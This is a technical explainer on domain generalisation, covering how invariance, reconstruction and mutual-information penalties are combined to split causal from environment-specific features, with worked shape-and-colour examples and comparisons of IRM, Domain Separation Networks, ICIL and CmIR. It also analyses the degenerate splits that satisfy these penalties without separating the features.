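# Separating causal from environment-specific features with invariance, reconstruction and mutual-information penalties, and how the separation fails

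## Causal features, environment-specific features and the quantities used to separate them

Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning concerned with training a predictor on data from several sources so that it still works on a new one. Each source is an *environment*, a setting such as a hospital or a camera position with its own distribution of inputs and labels. Predictors often do worse in a new environment. One family of remedies divides the features a neural network extracts from an input into two parts, one for the causes of the label and one for whatever changes with the environment.

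*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) illustrates the problem with a model that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease at eleven clinics in Thailand. The clinics differed in lighting, camera wear and the use of dilating eye drops. A damaged blood vessel is relevant to the diagnosis at every clinic, but brightness may be associated with disease at only one, for instance if nurses there tend to leave the light on for patients with poor sight. Brightness is then an environment-specific feature, meaning that its distribution, or its relation to the label, changes with the environment. It becomes *spurious* when a model relies on it. A causal feature helps determine the label by a mechanism that stays the same in every environment.

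Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using brightness. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the data and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss, and any feature that correlates with the label in the pool lowers that loss. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a classifier that sorted film descriptions into thrillers and romances. The researchers inserted a neutral word, "pine" or "ash", throughout each text, and the word matched the genre 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. The ERM classifier reached 81% accuracy on held-out data of the same kind and 15% once the researchers reversed the match. Agents can learn similar correlations. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent called web search on a mathematics question because the researchers had appended a cue that accompanied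 factual questions in training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes robot policies that follow an irrelevant visual cue instead of the instruction.

### Codes and causal models

An encoder is a function, nearly always a neural network, that turns an input into a list of numbers called a code. In the film experiment, the encoder was DistilBERT, a small language model that represented each text by 768 numbers, and the classifier was a single linear layer on top. A decoder rebuilds the input from the code, and its error shows how much of the input the code has lost. The separation methods use an encoder with two outputs, an invariant code and an environment code, and train it on a prediction loss plus penalties for lack of invariance, for reconstruction error and for mutual information between the codes. The names describe what each code is meant to contain, so its actual contents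 have to be tested.

A structural causal model specifies causes precisely, with one equation per variable that computes it from its direct causes, called parents, and independent noise. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which X₁ is random noise with variance σ², the label Y is X₁ plus more noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ is therefore a cause of the label, and X₂ is an effect of it. Each intervention replaces one or more equations and produces an environment. The paper allows only interventions that keep the graph free of cycles, leave the average of Y given its parents unchanged, and keep the variance of Y's noise within a finite range.

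Suppose two environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing Y on both variables gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. The regression on both variables fits better, but it relies almost entirely on X₂, which is an effect of the label, and its weights change with the environment. Its predictions would be badly wrong if an intervention set X₂ to a huge constant.

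### Shape and colour

Colored MNIST, the best-known test case in this literature, has the same difficulty in images. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled handwritten digits 0 for "0 to 4" and 1 for "5 to 9", flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and coloured each image red or green so that colour followed the flipped label at a rate that depended on the environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the images to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In that form:

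- S, the shape, is a fair bit.
- Y, the label, agrees with S 75% of the time in every environment.
- N, the colour, agrees with Y 90% of the time in the first training environment, 80% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

| Accuracy of the rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess Y = S | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Guess Y = N | 90% | 80% | 10% |

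Even a learner that sees both bits gets its best training accuracy by following colour. When shape and colour disagree, colour is right 75% of the time in the first environment and 57% in the second. ERM on the two bits therefore learns a rule that averages 85% accuracy in training but gets 10% in the test environment. On the images, Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% in training and 17.1% in testing, while a network trained on grey versions of the same digits reached 73.0% in testing.

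Shape does not carry all the information the input has about the label. In the first environment, the probability that Y = 1 is 75% given S = 1, 96% given S = 1 and N = 1, and 25% given S = 1 and N = 0. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call invariant features like shape *partially informative*. Invariant features are *fully informative* if the label is independent of the rest of the input given those features.

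The example becomes the fully informative case if N is a noisy copy of S rather than of Y, with the same agreement rates of 90%, 80% and 10%. Colour then predicts the label only through shape, with accuracies of 70%, 65% and 30%, and adds no information about the label once S is known. Ahuja and colleagues think most human-labelled datasets fit this case, because annotators label the object and ignore the background. They make an exception for blurred pictures, where an annotator may use the background to guess what the object is.

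### Mutual information

The mutual information of two variables is the number of bits that knowing one gives, on average, about the other:

I(S;N) = Σ p(s,n) · log₂ [ p(s,n) / (p(s) p(n)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

In the first training environment, S and N agree if the steps from shape to label and from label to colour both preserve the bit (0.75 × 0.9) or both flip it (0.25 × 0.1), which happens 70% of the time. The two agreeing pairs therefore have probability 0.35 each and the two disagreeing pairs 0.15 each, whereas every pair would have probability 0.25 if S and N were independent. The mutual information is 0.7 · log₂ 1.4 + 0.3 · log₂ 0.6, or about 0.12 bits. In the second environment, agreement is 65% and the mutual information is 0.07 bits. In the test environment, agreement drops to 30% but the mutual information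 is again 0.12 bits, because it depends only on how far agreement is from 50%.

So the true shape and the true colour are dependent in every environment, and a mutual-information penalty would stay above zero even if one code held exactly S and the other exactly N. The dependence is stronger in the variant, at 0.53 bits in the first environment.

### Two notions of invariance

Researchers use "invariant" for at least two different properties of a code Z. *Conditional invariance* means that the distribution of the label given the code, P(Y | Z), is the same in every environment. *Environment independence* means that the distribution of the code, P(Z), is the same in every environment. If the variable E records which environment an example came from, environment independence is I(Z;E) = 0. Conditional invariance is I(Y;E | Z) = 0, which means that among inputs with the same code, the environment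 gives no further information about the label. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, estimate I(Y;E | Z) as the difference in loss between a classifier that receives only the code and one that also receives the environment.

Environment independence and conditional invariance do not imply each other. If the code is colour, it is environment-independent, because it is red half the time and green half the time in all three environments. But the chance that Y = 1 given N = 1 is 90%, 80% and 10% in the three environments, so conditional invariance fails. Now suppose the code is shape, and S equals 1 half the time in one environment and 80% of the time in another, while Y still agrees with S 75% of the time in both. Conditional invariance holds because the label given the shape has the same distribution in both environments, but the code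 is not environment-independent because the distribution of shapes differs.

The first case shows that matching distributions across environments does not ensure low error in both. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs a one-dimensional problem that some classifier solves perfectly in both environments, then applies a transformation that aligns the two input distributions exactly. After the alignment, a lower error in one environment means a higher error in the other. Classifiers that use only colour have the same trade-off between the first training environment and the test environment.

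Violations of conditional invariance can also be small. With the two training environments mixed equally, I(Y;E | N) is only 0.014 bits, although a predictor that relies on colour is 65 percentage points less accurate in the test environment than one that relies on shape. In the variant, conditional invariance does not exclude colour at all, because a code that holds both bits satisfies it when the label depends on the pair only through S.

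The property to aim for depends on the causal structure. Wang and Veitch prove which property holds under each of three structures for a code that the spurious factors cannot affect. Such a code satisfies conditional invariance when the input mixes causes and effects of the label, and environment independence when the input causes the label and a hidden confounder also acts on the label. When the label causes the input, as with disease and retina, the code has the same distribution across environments among inputs that share a label. Enforcing the wrong condition can increase a model's dependence on spurious factors. Papers do not always distinguish these conditions. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) lists matching the code's distribution and matching the label's conditional distribution as separate aims, but *DivIL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a code independent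 of the environment in its training objective and then defines the invariance principle by a classifier that is optimal in all environments.

### Invariant Risk Minimization

That second definition comes from Arjovsky and colleagues. Earlier methods had searched for invariant subsets of measured variables, which is hopeless for pixels, so they proposed to learn the code and the classifier together. Write Φ for the encoder, w for the classifier on top of it, and Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) is the problem

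minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraints hold exactly when the average label given the code is the same in every environment, at all code values the environments share. This is equivalent to conditional invariance for a binary label, because the average determines the whole distribution, but it is weaker for a real-valued label, because the spread around the average may still vary between environments.

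Nested minimisation is impractical for neural networks. The usable version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction directly, fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1, and penalises the slope of the loss at that point:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ.

If the slope is non-zero, scaling all predictions up or down would reduce the loss in that environment, so the shared classifier is not optimal there.

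If the bits are coded as −1 and +1 and the loss is half the squared error, the colour predictor c·N, with c constant, has slope c(c − m), where m is the average of N·Y. This average is 0.8 in the first training environment and 0.6 in the second. The best compromise, c = 0.7, gives slopes of −0.07 and +0.07, and only c = 0 makes both slopes zero. For the shape predictor c·S, m is 0.5 in both environments, so c = 0.5 makes both slopes zero. Its total training loss is higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.51 for colour. The penalty on colour is only 0.0098λ, so shape has the lower penalised loss once λ exceeds about 24. Large weights are common in practice, and Grunenwald and colleagues chose 100.

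A zero slope means only that rescaling would not reduce the loss, which is a weaker condition than being optimal among all classifiers. Kamath and colleagues found that this difference matters even when the input is just two bits, shape and colour. In their example, shape disagreed with the label 10% of the time, while colour disagreed 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The test environment reversed the correlation between colour and label. The test loss was 0.18 for the full IRM problem, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the version of IRM with a linear classifier, which IRMv1 approximates.

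### What invariance leaves open

Setting c = 0 also removes every slope. It corresponds to a constant code, which can be perfectly invariant. Kamath and colleagues show that if colour may agree with the label at any rate strictly between 0 and 1, these bits have exactly two invariant predictors, the one that uses shape and the constant one. *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (2021) gives the general condition. If P(Z) and P(Y | Z) are both the same in every environment, so is their product, and summing over Z shows that the label proportions must be equal too. Where they are equal, a code that maps every input to 0 has both kinds of invariance, and only the prediction loss penalises it.

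An invariant feature need not cause the label, either. Kamath and colleagues draw the label first and then derive the shape from it, with 75% agreement. Every probability in the example stays the same, so shape is exactly as invariant as before, but it is now an effect of the label. Similarly, damaged vessels in a retina are a symptom of the disease.

The two orders behave differently when label proportions change. Suppose the label comes first and equals 1 half the time in one environment and 80% of the time in another. The chance that Y = 1 given S = 1 is then 75% in the first and 92% in the second, so conditional invariance no longer holds. Wang and Veitch class Colored MNIST as a problem where the label causes the input, and they showed that varying the label proportions makes IRM fail on a simplified version of it. Grunenwald and colleagues kept class proportions fixed in their film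 experiment for this reason.

Arjovsky and colleagues tie invariance to causation only for predictors that are invariant under every allowed intervention. Those predictors use only the label's direct causes. Training data cover a few environments, and how many are enough depends on further assumptions. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training environments, it would have passed every invariance test on them. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that IRM reduces to ERM when the training environments are statistically identical.

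## How the three penalties are combined and what each is meant to prevent

An invariance penalty on a single code can remove useful content along with spurious content, and a constant code satisfies it perfectly. The three-penalty methods add a second code for whatever the first one gives up, and a decoder that has to rebuild the input from both. Write X for the input, Y for the label, Z for the invariant code and U for the environment code. The encoder g computes both codes, the predictor h receives only Z, and the decoder r receives both. Training solves

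minimise L(Y, h(Z)) + λ₁ · R(Z) + λ₂ · I(Z;U) + λ₃ · ‖X − r(Z,U)‖² over g, h and r.

L is the prediction loss averaged over the environments, R measures how far the invariant code is from being invariant, and the three λs are positive weights that the researcher chooses.

Mai and Han (2026), in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, state the objective in this form. Their system, CmIR, predicts sentiment, humour and sarcasm from videos of people speaking, and it computes a separate pair of codes for each of the words, the sound and the picture. In their theory, R is the distance between P(Y | Z) in two environments, summed over all pairs of environments, and it is zero exactly when conditional invariance holds.

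The prediction loss and R act only on Z, so the environment code U learns only from the other two terms, and neither directly rewards U for containing environment-specific features. Those features are supposed to end up in U because the invariance penalty removes them from Z while the decoder still needs them to reconstruct the input.

Gholami, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation*, did include a direct reward. They wrote the whole objective in terms of mutual information, with E for the environment, and maximised

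λᵣ · I(X;(Z,U)) + λ_c · I(Y;Z) + λ_d · [ I(E;U) − I(E;Z) ].

The first term corresponds to reconstruction and the second to prediction. The bracket rewards information about the environment in U and penalises it in Z. Gholami and colleagues considered I(Z;U) intractable and relied on the bracket to keep the codes different. But the bracket does not penalise all duplication between them. For example, if shape has the same distribution in every environment, U can also encode it without penalty.

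### One training step

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, set out their training loop line by line. Their system, ICIL, learns to copy an expert's decisions from recordings made in several environments, for example a clinician's decisions to put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. The input is the current observation and the label is the expert's action. One step goes as follows:

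1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions. Each consists of an observation, the expert's action, the next observation and the name of the environment.
2. Compute Z for each observation with an encoder that all environments share, and U with an encoder that belongs to that environment alone.
3. Compute the prediction loss, which is the cross-entropy between the action probabilities the policy derives from Z and the expert's action.
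4. Feed Z to a classifier that predicts the environment, and compute the entropy of its output. The invariance penalty is minus this entropy, so it is lowest when the classifier gives every environment the same probability.
5. Advance Z and U by one time step with two learned models of the dynamics, decode the result into a predicted next observation, and compute the squared error.
6. Estimate the mutual information of Z and U with another network, the critic.
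7. Update the encoders, the dynamics models, the decoder and the policy to reduce these losses.
8. Update the environment classifier to recognise environments better from Z, and update the critic to give a higher estimate of the mutual information.

The encoder update makes environments harder to recognise from Z, and the classifier update makes the classifier better at recognising them. Without the classifier update, the encoder would be trained only against an outdated classifier. ICIL sums the encoder losses with equal weight. It also has a loss that trains only the policy and keeps its actions from leading to observations unlike the expert's.

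The critic T assigns a number to any pair of codes. Bica and colleagues compute

Î(Z;U) = mean of T(Zᵢ,Uᵢ) − log [ mean of exp T(Zᵢ,Uⱼ) ],

where Zᵢ and Uᵢ come from the same observation and j is the result of shuffling the batch. If the codes are independent, shuffled pairs look just like true pairs, and on unlimited data no critic can raise the estimate above zero. If U repeats part of Z, the critic can score matching pairs higher than mismatched ones, and the estimate rises. With the best possible critic and unlimited data, it equals the mutual information. How accurate it is for real critics and finite batches is a separate matter.

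### The argument for combining them

Entropy, written H, is the average number of bits needed to specify a variable, and it makes the argument exact for inputs with finitely many values. The encoder computes the codes from the input. If the decoder also recovers the input from the codes without error, each determines the other, so H(Z,U) = H(X). For any two variables, H(Z) + H(U) = H(Z,U) + I(Z;U). Together these give

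H(Z) + H(U) = H(X) + I(Z;U).

The left side is the total information in the two codes. Perfect reconstruction prevents this total from falling below the information in the input, and any excess is the mutual information between the codes, which they store twice. When the reconstruction and mutual-information penalties are both zero, the codes together hold all the information in the input without duplication. The invariance penalty removes environment-specific features from Z, so U must hold them, while the prediction loss keeps the causes of the label in Z.

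The two-bit example of shape and colour shows what each penalty contributes. The intended split puts shape in Z and colour in U. Suppose one penalty is missing:

| Missing penalty | A split that satisfies the other two | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Z holds shape and colour, U is constant | The predictor uses colour, as under ERM |
| Reconstruction | Z holds shape, U is constant | Neither code holds colour |
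| Mutual information | Z holds shape, U holds shape and colour | Both codes hold shape |

In the first training environment, the input has an entropy of 1.88 bits. The entropies of the codes in the last row total 2.88 bits, one bit more than the input, because the shape is encoded twice. The intended split also exceeds the input's entropy, by the 0.12 bits that shape and colour share.

Because of that surplus, the invariance penalty needs a large weight to favour the intended split. Suppose the two training environments are mixed in equal parts, the prediction loss is cross-entropy in bits, and the invariance penalty R is I(Y;E | Z). If Z holds both shape and colour, the loss is 0.51, compared with 0.81 for shape alone, and R is only 0.012 bits. Putting both in Z also reduces the mutual information from 0.09 bits to zero. The intended split therefore has the lower total only if λ₁, the weight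 on invariance, exceeds about 24 + 7λ₂, where λ₂ is the weight on mutual information. Raising λ₂ without also raising λ₁ favours the split that ERM would choose.

The failure in the middle row looks harmless, since the method is meant to produce a predictor that uses only shape. Reconstruction matters more directly in systems that also predict from the second code. *MISA* (2020), an earlier sentiment model, splits words, sound and picture into parts common to all three and parts specific to each, then uses both kinds for the final prediction. It includes a reconstruction loss because of the risk that a penalty for overlap would leave the specific encoder with an "orthogonal but unrepresentative vector". *Pattern-Calibrated Multimodal Prediction under Blockwise Missingness* (2026) gives the same reason and describes the failure as "arbitrary orthogonal noise".

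ICIL and CmIR predict from Z alone, so reconstruction can only help them indirectly. If U is constant, its mutual information with Z is zero whatever Z contains, and the mutual-information penalty has no effect on Z. Reconstruction forces U to carry information, which allows the penalty to affect Z. Reconstruction also depends on the penalty, because if U can copy the entire input, the decoder can ignore Z, and the reconstruction error no longer penalizes loss of content from Z.

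Mai and Han make the stronger claim that reconstruction retains all the information in the input, "preventing information loss and avoiding degenerate decomposition solutions", and that reconstruction and low mutual information together force Z to contain everything causal. They support this with a theorem in which all three weights grow without limit, but the largest weight in their experiments is 0.1.

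Some researchers who use these penalties want more than for the two codes together to keep all the information. In *Adversarial Alignment and Disentanglement for Cross-Domain CTR Prediction with Domain-Encompassing Features*, He, Tang and colleagues (2026) recommend products to shoppers by combining data from two kinds of shop. They added reconstruction to limit information loss, but they also object to strict invariance because it can remove useful information from the first code. For example, how often someone goes to the gym may be visible only in the sports data, yet it helps predict which clothes that person will buy. Their loss therefore encourages the first code to keep some content that the other shop lacks, and the final recommendation uses both kinds of code.

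### Reconstruction constrains only the pair

The reconstruction error does not depend on which code holds which feature. A decoder can rebuild shape and colour perfectly whether shape is in Z and colour in U, the two are exchanged, or both bits are in the same code. More generally, any reversible transformation can mix the two codes without changing the error, because the decoder can first undo it. Mutual information is also symmetric, since I(Z;U) = I(U;Z), so exchanging the codes does not change it. Only the prediction loss and the invariance penalty treat the codes differently, so they alone must determine which code receives a given feature.

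The decoder in *Domain Separation Networks* (Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues, 2016) constrains the codes even less, because it receives only their sum. Subtracting any vector from one code and adding it to the other leaves the sum unchanged, so the same decoder produces the same reconstruction.

*Coupled Transformer Autoencoder for Disentangling Multi-Region Neural Latent Dynamics* (2025) addresses this gap for recordings from two brain regions by adding a second reconstruction, from the shared code alone. The paper describes this as necessary because otherwise "shared information can shift into private subspaces". The extra term suits a problem where the shared code should hold everything the two regions have in common, but it would be riskier for separating causes from spurious features. Colour is part of the image, so a decoder given only Z makes a smaller error when Z includes colour,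 and the extra term would oppose the invariance penalty.

### Three systems compared

Domain Separation Networks established the pattern in 2016. Bousmalis and colleagues had labelled images from one domain, such as computer-generated traffic signs, and unlabelled images from another, such as photographs of real signs. Their model encodes each image as a "shared" code and a "private" code. One encoder computes the shared code for both domains, each domain has its own private encoder, and the classifier uses only the shared code. They feared that a shared code on its own would pick up noise that correlates with the features the domains have in common.

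Bousmalis and colleagues use two versions of the similarity loss. The first trains a domain classifier on the shared code and reverses the sign of the gradient before it reaches the encoder, so a single backward pass improves the classifier and makes the domains harder to distinguish. The second is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of codes within each domain with their similarity across domains. To reduce overlap between the shared and private codes, they multiply each coordinate of one by each coordinate of the other, sum each product over the batch, and penalise the squares of these sums. If the coordinates have mean zero, this pushes the covariances between the two codes towards zero, which is necessary for independence but not sufficient.

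The reconstruction loss is designed not to penalize a uniform error in brightness. It is the mean squared pixel error minus the square of the mean error, so it is zero if every pixel in the rebuilt image is too bright by the same amount. The codes can therefore omit overall brightness, which leaves more capacity for the shapes of objects. However, a loss of zero does not guarantee that the codes retain the whole input.

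Researchers still use the design. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) adapts Domain Separation Networks as a comparison model and keeps the decoder that receives the sum of the codes. *Learning from high-resolution 2D images to reconstruct 3D microstructures* (2026) splits the features of a teacher and a student network the same way and adds equally weighted alignment, orthogonality and reconstruction losses.

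CmIR differs most in its implementation, which replaces both the invariance measure and the mutual information of its theory with simpler quantities. Mai and Han's videos have no environment labels, so they create K artificial environments by adding Gaussian noise to each clip's feature vector, with environment e receiving e times the noise of the first. The encoder computes an invariant code for the clean vector and for each noisy version, and the invariance penalty is the sum of absolute differences between these codes over all K(K+1)/2 pairs. Mai and Han reason that requiring identical codes is stronger than requiring conditional invariance, because identical codes must produce identical predictions. The penalty also avoids training separate predictors for words, sound and picture.

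CmIR penalises inner products instead of mutual information. It normalises the codes, then takes the inner product of every clip's invariant code with every clip's environment code in the batch. Products from the same clip count fully, and those from different clips have a weight between 0 and 1. This weight matters because same-clip products can be zero even when the two codes contain the same information. For example, the vectors (a, b) and (b, −a) always have inner product zero, although each can be computed from the other. Only the products between different clips reveal this duplication, and their weight is 0.01 on one of the datasets.

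| | Bousmalis and colleagues | Bica and colleagues | Mai and Han |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | A labelled and an unlabelled set of images | Two or more sets of expert recordings | Noise levels added to the same features |
| Encoders | One shared, one private per domain | One shared, one per environment | One per modality, with two outputs |
| Invariance | Domain classifier with reversed gradient, or maximum mean discrepancy | Entropy of an environment classifier | Absolute difference between codes of the same clip |
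| Low overlap | Squared products of coordinates, summed over the batch | Neural estimate of mutual information | Inner products of whole codes |
| Reconstruction | Current image, ignoring uniform brightness error | Next observation, through learned dynamics | Current feature vector, squared error |

The reconstruction targets also determine what information each system can lose without a penalty. ICIL predicts the next observation, so its decoder does not need a momentary detail that does not affect that observation. CmIR reconstructs features that other networks have already extracted from the video, so its reconstruction loss cannot restore anything those networks left out.

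### Three notions of invariance

The similarity loss of Domain Separation Networks enforces environment independence by comparing the distributions of codes in the two domains, without using labels. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) calls this marginal invariance and contrasts it with a more targeted constraint, under which features may depend on the environment only as far as the label explains the dependence. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (2021) points out that marginal invariance is the wrong requirement when label proportions differ between environments. Bousmalis and colleagues limited themselves to a setting where it is reasonable, assuming that the domains differ mainly in low-level properties such as noise, resolution and colour, and that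 objects and poses have similar distributions in both. They left out Office, then the most common benchmark, because its domains also differ in what the pictures show.

ICIL's classifier likewise acts on the distribution of the code. Bica and colleagues justify this by assuming that the observations arise from an underlying state, and that both the distribution of this state and the expert's choice given the state are the same in every environment. A code that recovers this state has both environment independence and conditional invariance. They note that it meets the Environment Invariance Constraint, which *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) defines as conditional invariance alone. However, the loss enforces environment independence instead. If one hospital admits sicker patients than another, severity is predictive of the hospital, so the loss penalizes the code for encoding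 severity even if clinicians at both hospitals make the same decision for the same patient.

CmIR requires an input's code to stay the same when noise is added to the input. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes a related requirement as "an example-wise notion of invariance, not an invariance across environments". In CmIR's artificial environments, example-wise invariance also gives invariance across environments, because every clip appears in each environment with the same label. If each clip's code is the same in every environment, so are the distribution of the code and the distribution of the label given the code. But this is invariance to the noise level, and it need not extend to differences between real settings.

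Mai and Han give the example of a model that relies on a speaker's smile and misjudges someone who smiles while making a negative comment. Adding moderate noise to the features leaves the smile recognisable and the label unchanged, so smiling is equally associated with positive sentiment in every artificial environment. An encoder that detects smiles reliably despite the noise can keep them in the invariant code without being penalised. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) derives a condition under which the invariant features can be recovered. It requires every spurious component to show up in some difference between environments, and the smile does not.

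Mai and Han acknowledge that noise may not capture the complexity of real shifts and suggest using data from several real environments instead. On CMU-MOSI, one of their main benchmarks, K is 1, so the penalty compares each clip with a single noisy copy. A same-input penalty could discourage reliance on the smile if the pairs showed the same remark with and without it. Even then, *GRIT* (2025) notes that agreement between paired inputs does not by itself identify a causal graph.

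## Mathematical analysis: degenerate splits that satisfy the constraints

Suppose we have unlimited data, networks that can represent any function, an optimiser that finds the global minimum, and exact values of the mutual information, which in practice is estimated with error. Any remaining failure is then a fault of the objective. These failures are degenerate splits, which are pairs of codes that score well on the penalties without separating causal from environment-specific features.

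### Five splits of shape and colour

In the two-bit example, the shape S agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The colour N agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time in the test environment. We can define a third bit, S xor N, which is 0 if shape and colour are equal and 1 if they differ.

The table gives results for five splits, calculated directly from the example's probabilities rather than taken from published work. Accuracy is the average over the two training environments for the best predictor that uses only Z.

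| Invariant code Z | Environment code U | Conditional invariance | Zero mutual information | Exact reconstruction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | N | yes | no (0.12 and 0.07 bits) | yes | 75% | 75% |
| S | S xor N | yes | yes | yes | 75% | 75% |
| constant | S and N | yes | yes | yes | 50% | 50% |
| S and N | constant | no | yes | yes | 85% | 10% |
| N | S xor N | no | yes | yes | 85% | 10% |

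The true split, in the first row, fails because shape and colour are correlated.

The split in the second row satisfies every constraint. In the first environment, colour differs from shape in 30% of images whether the shape is 0 or 1, so the shape gives no information about U = S xor N. The decoder can still recover the colour by flipping the shape bit whenever U is 1. This split has the same prediction loss as the true split and a lower mutual-information penalty, so its objective value is lower for any positive weight λ₂.

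It is also the only solution, up to renaming the values. There are fifteen ways to group the four combinations of shape and colour, and each grouping is a possible invariant code. Three of them are conditionally invariant across the training environments: grouping by shape, grouping by whether the shape and colour bits agree, and putting everything in one group (a constant code). Agreement qualifies because the label is 1 half the time whether or not the bits agree. But agreement and the constant code both leave the predictor at 50% accuracy, so shape has the lowest prediction loss of the three. Given Z = S, the environment code must distinguish the two colours within each shape and have the same distribution for both shapes, and only S xor N does both.

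This split does not harm the predictor, which uses only the shape. But a probe trained on the environment code U alone could predict neither shape nor colour, because U = S xor N is independent of each. A swap test would also fail. If one image has shape 1 and colour 1, and another has shape 0 and colour 0, both have U = 0. Decoding the first image's shape with the second image's environment code therefore gives colour 1, when a successful swap would give the second image's colour, 0.

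Only the prediction loss excludes the empty invariant code in the third row, because all its penalties are zero. Its prediction loss is 1 bit, compared with 0.81 bits for shape, so its total loss is always higher than the second row's, but it can be lower than the true split's. Shape and colour share 0.09 bits over the pooled training data, so once λ₂ exceeds about 2, the penalty on the true split outweighs its advantage in prediction.

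The last two rows fail only on conditional invariance. If the invariance penalty requires only that the features be independent of the environment, the last split, (N, S xor N), passes every test, because colour on its own is independent of the environment. Its prediction loss of 0.61 bits is also lower than shape's, so the optimum is a predictor that uses only colour and gets 10% accuracy in the test environment. The similarity loss of Domain Separation Networks and the environment classifier in ICIL both enforce independence from the environment.

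### Beyond two bits

The agreement code extends to continuous colour. Suppose an image has a continuous hue correlated with its shape. Let U be the rank of the image's hue among all images with the same shape, scaled to run from 0 to 1. U is uniformly distributed for every shape, so it is independent of Z. Shape and rank together determine the hue, so reconstruction is exact. The same construction works whenever the environment-specific feature has a continuous distribution given the causal one.

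With discrete features, the constraints may instead have no good solution. Suppose colour in the first environment matches the label 90% of the time when the label is 1, but 80% when it is 0. Colour is then 1 in 72.5% of images with shape 1 and in 37.5% of images with shape 0. No relabelling of the colours makes these two distributions equal, so an encoder that must satisfy independence and reconstruction exactly cannot keep Z = S, even though S is the causal feature.

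### Independence penalties and correlated factors

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, state the underlying conflict as a proposition. Let s₁ and s₂ be two true factors and z₁ and z₂ the codes meant to hold them. If I(s₁;s₂) > 0, then enforcing I(z₁;z₂) = 0 implies I(zₖ;sₖ) < H(sₖ) for at least one of the two. At least one code must lack some information about its own factor, because if z₁ determined s₁ and z₂ determined s₂, the codes would share at least as much information as the factors do. In the split (S, S xor N), only the environment code lacks information about its factor, and its mutual information with colour is zero.

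Satisfying the constraints can also make predictions worse. Funke and colleagues solved a linear problem in closed form. Its two Gaussian factors have a correlation of 0.8 in training and are observed with noise. A linear map produces one code per factor, and the model predicts each factor from its own code. They compared three objectives by the share of the factors' variance that the predictions explain.

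| Objective | Training data, correlation 0.8 | Test data, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Prediction loss, codes independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Prediction loss, codes independent given either factor | 90.9% | 90.9% |

With the prediction loss alone, the model uses each factor to compensate for noise in the other, which stops working when the correlation disappears. Forcing the codes to be independent increases the error even on the training data, because uncorrelated predictions cannot match correlated targets. The nonlinear constructions above avoid this extra error by distorting the environment code, but that doesn't work here because each code has to predict its factor through a linear map.

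The last row replaces I(z₁;z₂) with conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the codes share once a third variable is known. Funke and colleagues require I(z₁;z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁;z₂ | s₂) = 0. These conditions permit only the dependence between codes that the factors account for. In the linear problem, the best solution under these conditions inverts the process that generated the data.

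For the two bits, the second condition distinguishes the first two rows of the table. For the true split, the codes share no information once the colour is known. For (S, S xor N), the colour and U together determine the shape, and the conditional mutual information in the first environment is 0.88 bits. But the condition requires colour labels during training, which the three-penalty systems don't have. Funke and colleagues also say their approach relies on knowing in advance which correlations the model should ignore.

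Conditioning the mutual-information penalty on Y would need no extra labels. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes why this could work for coloured digits, where the colour depends on the class label but is independent of the particular digit within a class. So I(S;N | Y) = 0 and the true split passes, while the agreement split (S, S xor N) has a penalty of 0.41 bits in the first environment. If colour copies the shape instead of the label, the true split has the 0.41-bit penalty and the agreement split has zero. Choosing what to condition on therefore requires knowing the causal structure that the method was supposed to discover.

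### When the label depends only on shape

In the fully informative variant, colour copies the shape at the same rates of 90%, 80% and 10%. All five splits still allow exact reconstruction. The other properties, again calculated directly, are as follows.

| Invariant code Z | Environment code U | Conditional invariance | Zero mutual information | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
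| S | N | yes | no (0.53 and 0.28 bits) | 75% | 75% |
| S | S xor N | yes | yes | 75% | 75% |
| constant | S and N | yes | yes | 50% | 50% |
| S and N | constant | yes | yes | 75% | 75% |
| N | S xor N | no | yes | 67.5% | 30% |

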